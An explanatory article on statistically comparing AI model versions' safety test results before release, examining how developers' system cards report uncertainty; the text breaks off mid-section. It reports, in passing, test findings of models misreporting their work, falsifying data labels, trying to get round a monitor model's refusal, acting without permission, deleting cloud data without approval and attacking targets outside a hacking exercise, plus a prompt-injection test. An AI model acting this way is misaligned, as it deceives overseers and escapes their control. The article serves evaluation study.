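# Comparing the safety of AI model versions before release: the statistics of deciding whether an update is better or worse

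## What it means to compare two versions on a safety test

Before releasing a new version of a language model, an AI developer runs safety tests on both the new version (the candidate) and the one already in service (the incumbent), and judges whether behaviour improved, worsened or stayed about the same. This judgement is based on counts of bad answers, which vary by chance. If the candidate gives more bad answers, it may be worse, or the difference may be due to the particular prompts in the test and the answers the two versions happened to give.

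Statistics can measure this uncertainty but not remove it, and many evaluators don't measure it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the model with the higher figure better, even though a single model's accuracy can vary between runs by more than the gap between two models.

### From a set of items to a decision

A comparison starts with a set of test cases, called items. Each item is a prompt, a scripted conversation, or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Each version answers every item, once or several times. Repetition matters because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) then decides whether each answer was harmful.

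The share of harmful verdicts estimates the version's harm rate, which is the probability that its answer to an item from a stated population will get a harmful verdict. Whoever decides on the release uses the candidate's harm rate minus the incumbent's to choose whether to release the candidate, repair and retest it, or keep the incumbent.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to keep its existing model instead of launching GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according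 to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). For most releases the choice is less obvious, because the difference between versions is small and could be real or could be noise.

### Twelve harmful answers against eighteen

Suppose a developer has 400 items and takes one answer per item from each version. The grader marks 12 of the incumbent's answers as harmful and 18 of the candidate's. These numbers are invented, and everything below them in the table is calculated from them.

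| | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers out of 400 | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Estimated harm rate | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |
| Standard error | 0.85 points | 1.04 points | 1.34 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.3% to 4.7% | 2.5% to 6.5% | −1.1 to +4.1 points |

If the developer repeated the test with another 400 items of the same kind, the rates would differ slightly. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for yes-or-no verdicts on independent items: √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This calculation treats the versions as if they had answered separate sets of items. Because they answered the same items, a paired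 comparison, which uses the item-by-item differences, usually gives a smaller standard error, but it requires the individual verdicts, which can't be recovered from the totals of 12 and 18.

A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If evaluators repeatedly computed such intervals and their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here, the interval for the difference between the two versions runs from an improvement of about one point to a worsening of about four. The interval for the difference is the one that matters, but readers often check whether the two versions' separate intervals overlap instead. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) show in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that two intervals can overlap while the difference between the estimates is statistically significant.

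The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the two versions have the same harm rate. If that were true, and every other assumption behind the calculation held, a gap of 1.5 points or more in either direction would turn up in about 26% of such tests. The p-value is therefore 0.26. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, and this one is well above that. A developer worried only that the update is worse could run a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in that direction. The p-value would then be 0.13, which is also above 0.05.

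A test of this kind can produce a false positive, which indicates a difference between versions that have the same harm rate, or a false negative, which misses a real difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and it is low in the example. If the true harm rates were 3.0% and 4.5%, the two-sided test would reach significance only about one time in five. Even if the candidate's true rate were 6%, double the incumbent's, the test would detect the difference only about 54% of the time.

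### What the p-value leaves out

The p-value does not give the probability that the candidate is worse, which is what the person deciding would like to know. Its calculation assumes that the two versions have equal harm rates, so it cannot also be the probability that the rates are equal. Nor does a p-value of 0.26 mean that there is a 26% chance that luck alone produced the gap, a reading that Greenland and colleagues call completely backwards.

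A high p-value is also weak support for "no change". Suppose we instead test the hypothesis that the candidate's true harm rate is three points higher. The observed gap of 1.5 points is halfway between zero and three, so with the same standard error this hypothesis also gets a p-value of 0.26. The data fit a doubling of the harm rate as well as they fit no change, so they give a developer no reason to read "not significant" as "not worse".

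A p-value also doesn't measure the size or importance of a difference. It depends partly on the number of test items, so a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large test and a serious one can fail to reach significance in a small test. A rise of 1.5 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers would mean 15,000 more of them per million requests of the kind tested. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many such requests arrive and what the answers enable people to do. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar present the American Statistical Association's 2016 position that business and policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The association accepts that practical decisions often require a yes or no, but says the answer should also take into account the study's design, the quality of the measurements and evidence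 from elsewhere.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found these mistakes at every level of training. In one study, 80% of methodology instructors gave at least one wrong answer to six questions about a significant result. The format of a result makes some difference. Among Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval. This is a fair argument for showing the interval to whoever decides on a release, although the review also found that many people misread intervals.

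### Who pays for a wrong decision

Each of the test's two errors leads to a different wrong decision and harms different people. After a false positive for worsening, the developer holds back a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent. The developer loses time and revenue, and its engineers may look for a fault that does not exist. Users wait longer for a more capable model, and if the candidate was actually safer, they remain exposed to the incumbent's higher harm rate.

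After a false negative, the developer releases a version that does more harm. The company bears some of the consequences through reputational damage or legal action, but much of the harm falls on users and on third parties who never used the product and had no say in its release.

The conventional cut-off of 0.05 treats these groups unequally. It holds the chance of a false alarm to about 5% when the two harm rates are equal, but it sets no limit on the chance of a miss, which in the example is about 80% for a true rise of 1.5 points. Greenland and colleagues point out that, in general, a test with a cut-off of 0.05 and power below 95% favours the null hypothesis. In a release decision the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no worse, so the test favours release, whereas in medicine it is usually that a new drug does nothing, which works against whoever wants to sell the drug.

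The mathematics allows a developer to choose a different arrangement. The developer can run a larger test, accept more false alarms, or reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any worsening is smaller than a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it decided beforehand to accept.

### These items, new items, and use

In the example, "the candidate is worse" could mean that it does worse on the 400 test items, on other items of the same kind, or once people use the model. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

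For these 400 items, randomness in the models' answers is the only source of chance, assuming the grader is consistent. If each version always gave the same answer to a given prompt, the candidate would have failed exactly six more items than the incumbent, and that difference would have no standard error. Real models' answers vary, but the developer can shrink the uncertainty about these 400 items towards zero by running each item more times and averaging the results.

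Repeating the same 400 items is not enough to predict results on new ones, because the 400 are themselves a sample. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Repetition reduces only the second part, and reducing the first requires more questions. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

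*New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the larger universe of similar questions. NIST tested 22 leading language models on three sets of questions and found wider intervals for generalized accuracy, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the larger universe. The standard error of 1.34 points in the invented example applies to the larger universe and would overstate the uncertainty about performance on the 400 items alone.

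Even a firm conclusion about new items assumes that the 400 test items resemble a random sample from some larger set. But people write most safety items to probe particular weaknesses, so the harm rate describes the kinds of requests the test writers thought of. Ordinary users send a different mix of requests, through products that add their own instructions and filters.

The setting in which two versions are tested can change which one looks safer. The system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. Anthropic put single harmful requests in seven languages to several of its models, both through the bare programming interface and on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, precedes each conversation. On the bare interface, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the requests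 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to 3.66%. On claude.ai, the rates were 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 therefore looked less safe than Opus 5 in the first setting and safer in the second. Testing more requests would have made each figure more precise but would not have settled which setting should count. Neither setting fully matched real use, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that it applies in production.

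### The same problem in economics

Economists have long faced a similar decision. A central bank may have two models that forecast inflation. Each month, it compares both forecasts with the actual figure and scores each error using a loss function. It then subtracts one model's loss from the other's and tests whether the average of these monthly differences, called loss differentials, is far enough from zero to justify changing models. The safety example fits this form if a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer has a loss of 0. The average loss differential, candidate minus incumbent, is then 6/400, or 0.015, which is the same 1.5-point difference as before.

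Forecasting losses are noisy and depend on one another. An oil shock can worsen two competing forecasts in the same month, and bad months tend to come in runs. Safety tests show similar patterns. A cleverly written prompt can defeat both versions, and translations of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed a test of equal accuracy that allows for both kinds of dependence and works with many loss functions. Economists later extended the approach to choosing among many models.

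Forecasters also have to interpret differences that are not statistically significant. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with the naive rule that tomorrow's value of the S&P 500 share index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the networks made larger squared errors than the rule, but neither difference was significant. The paper attributes this to the test's lack of power and cautions against concluding that the networks matched the rule. Similarly, a developer whose two versions gave 12 and 18 harmful answers cannot conclude from a nonsignificant difference that they are equally safe.

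Comparing two model versions differs from comparing two economic forecasts in several ways. A forecast can eventually be checked against a published figure, but a model's answer can be checked only against a grader's opinion. Test items have no natural order, unlike the months in a series of forecasts. Every forecast also has some error, while a well-behaved model may give a harmful answer on one item in a thousand or fewer. These differences raise the questions of how much of the economists' method applies to the release of an AI model, and which mistakes would remain even if developers applied it perfectly.

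## What developers report when they release a new version

In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card for a new flagship model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two different sets of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra mostly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both cards show results for old and new versions side by side, and both sometimes include a measure of uncertainty. But they usually omit at least one of the numbers a reader would need to check whether a given difference could be noise.

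### The undefined ± in Anthropic's results

Anthropic's test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, such as illegal substances and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on this test over the bare programming interface. The harmless-response rates in the table below are Anthropic's, for models on that interface, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| | Harmless responses | Harm rate | Fable 5.1's harm rate is higher by | Gap in standard errors if ± is one standard error | Gap in standard errors if ± is a 95% half-width |
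|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 5.33% | – | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 3.66% | 1.67 points | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 3.33% | 2.00 points | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 3.06% | 2.27 points | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | 2.91% | 2.42 points | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Neither the caption of Anthropic's table nor the text around it explains the ±. The sign can mean either one standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. In the comparison with Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, if each ± is one standard error, the standard error of the difference is √(0.73² + 0.16²), or 0.75 points, and the gap is 2.2 standard errors. The p-value is then about 0.03, and the 95% interval for the rise in the harm rate runs from 0.2 to 3.1 points. If each ± is a 95% half-width, the standard error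 of the difference is only 0.38 points and the gap is 4.4 standard errors. The p-value is then about 0.00001, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 2.4 points. A developer that had run dozens of such tests might reasonably attribute a p-value of 0.03 to chance, but not one of 0.00001.

Other figures in the same chapter suggest that the ± values are 95% half-widths rather than standard errors. In a test about suicide and self-harm on the consumer site claude.ai, Fable 5 had a harmless rate of 99.91% (± 0.11), which is a harm rate of 0.09%. When k answers out of n are harmful and k is small, the harm rate is k/n and its standard error is about (√k)/n. If there is even one harmful answer, the harm rate is therefore at least as large as its standard error. Under this formula, 0.11 points is too large to be the standard error of a 0.09% harm rate, even allowing for rounding. As a 95% half-width, however,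 0.11 fits three harmful answers in about 3,200. Fable 5.1's result on single child-safety requests, 99.90% (± 0.15), also has a ± value larger than the harm rate. The caption does not say what the ± values are, and this inference would fail if Anthropic used a less common formula.

The ± of 0.73 for Fable 5.1 is also strangely large. If the figures are 95% half-widths, they correspond to about 26,000 independent answers for Fable 5, about 27,000 for Mythos 5, about 53,000 for Opus 5 and about 55,000 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 may have twice as many because Anthropic pools results with and without "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes out before its answer) when users can choose either. Fable 5.1 always uses thinking, so we would expect about 27,000 answers and a ± of about 0.27, but the reported 0.73 corresponds to only 3,600 answers.

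A smaller test is unlikely to be the explanation, because on requests about disordered eating alone, Fable 5.1's ± corresponds to about 1,700 answers, close to the roughly 1,800 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic may have calculated the overall figure differently for this model, or the number may be a misprint. With a ± of 0.27, the gap to Opus 5 would be about ten standard errors.

On all of these readings, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers more often than Opus 5, and chance does not easily explain the difference if the answers are independent of one another. Anthropic acknowledges the decline and describes the harmless rate as "somewhat below that of recent Claude models". That wording is mild for a harm rate almost 50% higher than Opus 5's and 83% higher than Mythos 5's.

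Anthropic also looked at where the extra failures came from. Most of the gap to Opus 5 involved illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says that it grades this test strictly on purpose, and that many of the failing answers actively discouraged drug use. These details are useful for a release decision because they help show how bad the extra failures are, which a standard error can't do, but they don't establish whether the extra failures are real or due to chance.

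### "Comparable" and "not statistically significant"

When a gap is smaller, whether it is statistically significant can depend on what the ± means. On single requests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 had a harmless rate of 95.69% (± 0.96) and Mythos 5 had 97.88% (± 0.66), so Fable 5.1's harm rate was about twice as high (4.31% compared with 2.12%). If ± means one standard error, the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for significance. If it means a 95% half-width, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, well past the cut-off. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 "performed comparably" to Mythos 5.

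It uses almost the same word for a very different result in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which a second language model plays the user. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time (± 14) and Mythos 5 54% of the time (± 14), a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors. "Comparable" therefore describes both a difference that is probably real and one that the test was much too small to distinguish from noise. Elsewhere Anthropic describes results as "likely within noise" or, for child-safety conversations, "within the margin of error", without a rule for when each phrase applies.

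The formatting of the tables has a similar problem. Anthropic prints the highest harmless rate in bold and underlines the second highest. On claude.ai, the bold figure is Fable 5's 99.54% (± 0.07), ahead of Fable 5.1's 99.53% (± 0.08). These results are no reason to prefer either model. Bolding the higher one is a small example of the habit Chandrahas criticised, declaring a model better because its figure is higher.

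OpenAI refers to statistical significance at least once, when reporting how its models respond to disallowed requests that combine text and images. It writes that Astra generally improved on Sol but that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". The passage does not include the test used, a p-value or the number of items, so a reader cannot tell how large a regression the test could have missed.

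OpenAI also applies statistical significance unevenly, using it to qualify the one result that got worse but not the improvements in the same passage. In the card's overview, it describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios. The overview gives no test for either claim, so readers have to guess whether "significantly" has its statistical meaning or just means "a lot".

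OpenAI reports uncertainty most clearly in its static jailbreak tests, where it ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against each model. It explains that the brackets show 95% confidence intervals, whereas Anthropic does not specify what its ± represents. Both companies report uncertainty for each version's rate but leave the reader to work out the interval for the difference between versions.

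### Rates without counts

OpenAI publishes some of its most important results only as percentages. In one test, it gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, and recorded how often they caused harm such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment. Sol did so in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The missing number of tasks hardly matters here, because a fall that large would be convincing with even a few hundred tasks.

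In the same table, OpenAI also gives results with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. OpenAI reports that this policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes further. The rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. If the two sets of results were independent, OpenAI would need about 15,000 tasks in each setting for a fall from 3.4% to 3.0% to be statistically significant. It gives neither the number of tasks nor an interval, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy made any difference to Astra.

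For another test, the published counts let a reader estimate the uncertainty in the result. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had each version write a new final turn from the same starting point. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, the range that includes deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. OpenAI reports this as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 69% fewer. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

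OpenAI's summaries of work by outside testers also contain usable counts:

- Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Sol did so in 36 of 100.
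- The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The 95% interval for Sol, calculated from Apollo's counts, is roughly 27% to 45%. Astra had a hundred times as many runs as Sol, but the two rates are so far apart that the imbalance does not affect the comparison.

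### Not published and not done

The table below shows what the two companies disclose about their methods. It covers Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, mental-health conversations and cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's tests of model safety, robustness and alignment.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 160 conversations in a test on influence operations; not stated for single harmful requests | 54,218 tasks in the Codex test; not stated for workplace tasks |
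| Repeated runs | Eight per model in one cyber test; not stated for harmful requests | Up to 15 attempts per scenario in Gray Swan's test; one new turn per version in the Codex test |
| Intervals | ± on most rates, undefined | 95% intervals for static jailbreaks; none for workplace tasks |
| Named significance test | None | None, although OpenAI calls one result "not statistically significant" |
| Paired analysis | Older models re-tested, but only overall rates published | Both versions given the same Codex tasks, but only totals published |
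| Allowance for clusters | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Correction for many tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Margin or release rule | No largest acceptable worsening stated | A "safety bar", with no number |

A gap in this table means that the company did not publish the detail, though its staff may have done the work. Anthropic must have used some formula to calculate its ±, and OpenAI presumably ran some test before it called a difference not significant. Reporting these details would take a sentence or two.

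The paired analysis would also need the number of tasks that drew a serious flag for Astra alone, for Sol alone, and for both, which readers can't work out from the totals of 34 and 73. OpenAI's records should contain these counts, because both versions completed the same Codex tasks. OpenAI could publish the counts without revealing any of the tasks, and developers have good reasons to keep test prompts secret.

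Neither company indicates whether it accounts for clusters of related results or for the number of tests. Anthropic's results probably include such clusters, because its single requests span seven languages and its influence-operations test draws ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. A ± that ignored them could be too small. The companies also don't explain whether their intervals describe performance on these particular items or on new ones of the same kind, the distinction that NIST drew in February.

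The missing non-inferiority margin differs from the other omissions because, if a company published the margin only after the release, outsiders could not tell whether the company had chosen it before seeing the results.

### Why one card does not compare with the next

Both companies warn against comparing safety scores from different cards. Anthropic notes that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Both companies rightly re-test older models under the new conditions, which makes the comparison within one card fairer but means that scores don't form a continuous series across cards.

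Developers can change a test substantially between releases. Anthropic has replaced its test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful. In another test, an automated attacker tries to get a model to assist with hacking. Anthropic removed two tasks from this test, added seven, upgraded one of its graders and settled on eight runs per model, then re-tested four models. A model's score on either test may therefore differ from its score in an older card even if the model hasn't changed.

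The older model in a comparison can change too. OpenAI compares Astra with the latest versions of its older models, which may differ from the versions it launched. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, OpenAI introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, so two models with the same name were in service at once. Anthropic's pooling of results across thinking settings causes a related problem. If Opus 5's rate averages answers with and without thinking, while Fable 5.1's includes only answers with thinking, part of the gap between them may come from the setting rather than the version.

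Changing the set of test items also changes the scale. For its earlier GPT-5.2 model, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all of its models had consistently handled safely. The difference in the number of failures between versions stays the same, but there are fewer items, so every harm rate rises and the gap in percentage points widens. The "instant" version of GPT-5.2 did worse on this test than its predecessor, and OpenAI attributed some of the errors to problems with the grader. OpenAI's current main benchmark consists of cases that existing models handled poorly, so its rates are also unrepresentative of ordinary use.

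Developers may also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and revised it three times that month. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, and added an appendix with Astra's results on updated versions of the alignment tests. Anyone citing an alignment score for Astra therefore has to specify the version of the test.

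OpenAI soon published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The October 7 update has sections on two tests, MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception, that have no sections of their own in the September card's health and alignment chapters. It also has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate section on the static tests, which were the ones with stated 95% intervals.

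Outside researchers have complained about how developers explain their evaluation scores, as well as about the scores themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published scores, and that the launch post carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that re-running evaluations under different conditions is quick and better for marketing. They also said the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, including an internal test of how often the model makes things up.

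A model's highest score across several effort levels is biased upwards, though it can be defended as showing what the model can do at its best. If the true score were the same at five effort levels, the highest of five independent results would exceed it by about 1.2 standard errors on average. The bias partly cancels if the developer also uses the highest score for the older model. Many of the alignment results in the Astra card avoid the problem because OpenAI reports them at a single setting, maximum effort.

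### The bar for release

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states how much worse than the incumbent a candidate must be for the company to block its release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do describe levels of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, at which the company must add safeguards. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a version could stay below all of them and still give more harmful answers than the one it replaces.

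A measured decline in safety does not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model. It released Fable 5.1 even though the model did worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests. Anthropic's automated behaviour audit also found a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour compared with Opus 5, but an improvement over Mythos 5. Whether Fable 5.1 would pass a rule of "no worse than the incumbent" therefore depends on which model is the incumbent, and Anthropic uses different baselines in different parts of the system card. Anthropic could cite the claude.ai system prompt in support of the release, since it removed most of the harmful answers to single requests, but developers who call the model directly do not get that protection unless they write their own system prompt.

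A threshold also leaves room for judgement after the results are in. Anthropic tested how well a variant of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had come close to the top of the scale and the targets were simulated, not human. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could presumably have raised them before the test and decided then what a score in that range would mean.

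OpenAI writes that it tests Astra without its outer safeguards to make sure the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". It has also introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before wider use inside the company. It gives no pass mark for either. Ray reported OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The reported explanation includes neither a number nor the names of the tests that decided the matter.

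The failings in honesty and asking permission that Zeff reported in GPT-6.1 Astra resemble behaviours that OpenAI had measured in GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. In one test, a second model refused to approve an agent's action, and OpenAI recorded whether the agent tried to get round the refusal. Sol did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If a later candidate tried to get round the refusal in 1% of runs, it would be worse than GPT-6 Astra and better than Sol, and without a published margin an outsider could not predict whether OpenAI would release it.

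## Testing the difference item by item

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same Codex tasks, so OpenAI can subtract one version's result from the other's on each task and test whether the average difference is far from zero. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test for economic forecasts uses the same subtraction, and the statistician Quinn McNemar published a version for yes-or-no results in 1947.

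### The Diebold–Mariano test

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) introduces the test with two sets of inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from bond prices. The survey forecasts have an average squared error of 1.80, compared with 1.92 for those from bond prices. Over any limited period, one set will have a lower error than the other even if the two are equally accurate in the long run, so the test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

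With T months of forecasts, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each month t, compute the loss differential, d_t = L(candidate's error) − L(incumbent's error), where L is the loss function.
2. Take the average of the T differentials, d̄.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), where γ₀ is the variance of d_t and γ_j is the covariance between differentials j months apart.
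4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(ω²/T). If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The standard error includes covariances because the forecast periods overlap. A forecast made in January for July and one made in February for August both miss an oil shock in May, so their errors tend to be large together. T such months contain less information than T independent ones, and positive covariances widen the standard error accordingly. For forecasts made h months ahead, Diebold and Mariano include the covariances up to γ_(h−1), because the errors of optimal forecasts made h or more months apart are uncorrelated.

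The test's one assumption is that the loss differentials have a constant mean and variance over time, and that the covariance between two of them depends only on how far apart they are. Diebold stresses that the forecasts can come from a secret model, a survey or an expert's hunch, since the calculation uses only the losses. This makes the test easy to apply to language models, whose inner workings nobody can write down as an equation.

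In small samples, the test too often finds a difference where none exists. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by √((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T) and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. With 16 forecasts made six months ahead (T = 16, h = 6), the multiplier is 0.66. A DM statistic of 2.5, which would be significant under the normal distribution, shrinks to 1.6, below the t distribution's cut-off of 2.13.

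Even the corrected test can fail when h is large. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) simulated this case of 16 forecasts at six steps ahead. The estimated variance was negative about 20% of the time, and the statistic can't be computed when that happens. With eight forecasts, the variance was negative more than 40% of the time. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) used a more reliable method to re-examine professional forecasters' record against a naive rule, and concluded that part of the forecasters' apparent advantage was spurious.

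### From months to test items

| Forecast comparison | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Month t, out of T | Item i, out of n |
| Loss from the forecast error | 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, or a severity score |
| Loss differential d_t | Candidate's loss minus incumbent's loss on item i |
| Constant mean and variance over time | Items drawn at random from one population |
| Covariances γ₁, γ₂, … | No counterpart if items are independent |
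| Forecast horizon h | Set to 1 |

The covariance terms have no direct use in a safety test because the items have no time order. If a developer kept these terms, shuffling the prompts would change the standard error even though the evidence was the same. Results do have a time order if the developer compares versions on live traffic from day to day. In a fixed test, related items such as translations of one prompt make results dependent, but clustered standard errors account for this without needing an order.

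If the items are independent, h is 1 and the long-run variance is γ₀, the sum of squared deviations from d̄ divided by n. The corrected statistic is then √(n − 1) × d̄ / √γ₀. This equals d̄ / (s/√n), where s² is the sample variance, which divides the same sum by n − 1. The test is therefore the ordinary paired t-test, and s/√n is the paired standard error that Miller recommends for language models. With 400 items, the small-sample multiplier is 0.999 and the t cut-off is 1.97, so neither refinement makes a practical difference.

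For independent items, Diebold and Mariano's formula adds nothing to Miller's. Their approach is still useful because the loss can take any form that reflects what the decision-maker cares about. A developer could count a mildly inappropriate answer as 1 and usable instructions for a weapon as 10. Suppose only the candidate fails on seven items, each time mildly, and only the incumbent fails on another item, severely. The candidate is worse by number of failures, with seven to the incumbent's one, but better by weighted loss because its total is 7 and the incumbent's is 10.

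Such weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 400 items with no other differences, the weighted loss differential would average −0.0075 with a standard error of 0.026. The developer could conclude almost nothing from this, because one severe answer dominates the result. *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) found a related weakness by simulating models that predict extreme financial losses. With up to two years of daily data, the Diebold–Mariano test had little power against models that understated the most extreme risks, and it sometimes rejected equality in favour of the worse model. Only a tiny fraction of days carried information about which model was better.

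### McNemar's test

With yes-or-no verdicts, each loss differential is 1, 0 or −1. Let b be the number of items on which only the candidate gave a harmful answer, and c the number on which only the incumbent did. The difference in harm rates is (b − c)/n. Items on which both versions gave a harmful answer, or neither did, add nothing to b − c.

If the two versions have the same harm rate, an item on which they disagree is equally likely to count against either one. McNemar's test therefore checks whether b is surprisingly far from half of b + c. The test statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% cut-off is 3.84. It is almost the square of the paired t statistic. The only substantive difference is that McNemar's test calculates the variance as if the harm rates were equal.

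For small counts, an evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of approximating them. Chandrahas's software does this when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version throughout, in a one-sided form that tests only for deterioration.

McNemar's test requires a single yes-or-no verdict per item. When a developer averages several answers to each prompt, or grades severity, the loss can take intermediate values. The paired t-test and the permutation test both still work. The permutation test repeatedly swaps the two versions' results at random within each item and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues recommend it for these scores because reducing them to yes or no loses information.

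### The same totals with different overlap

In the earlier example, the incumbent gave 12 harmful answers on 400 items and the candidate gave 18. With those totals, both versions could have failed on 11 of the same items, for example, or on only one. These figures are again invented, and the rest of the table is calculated from them.

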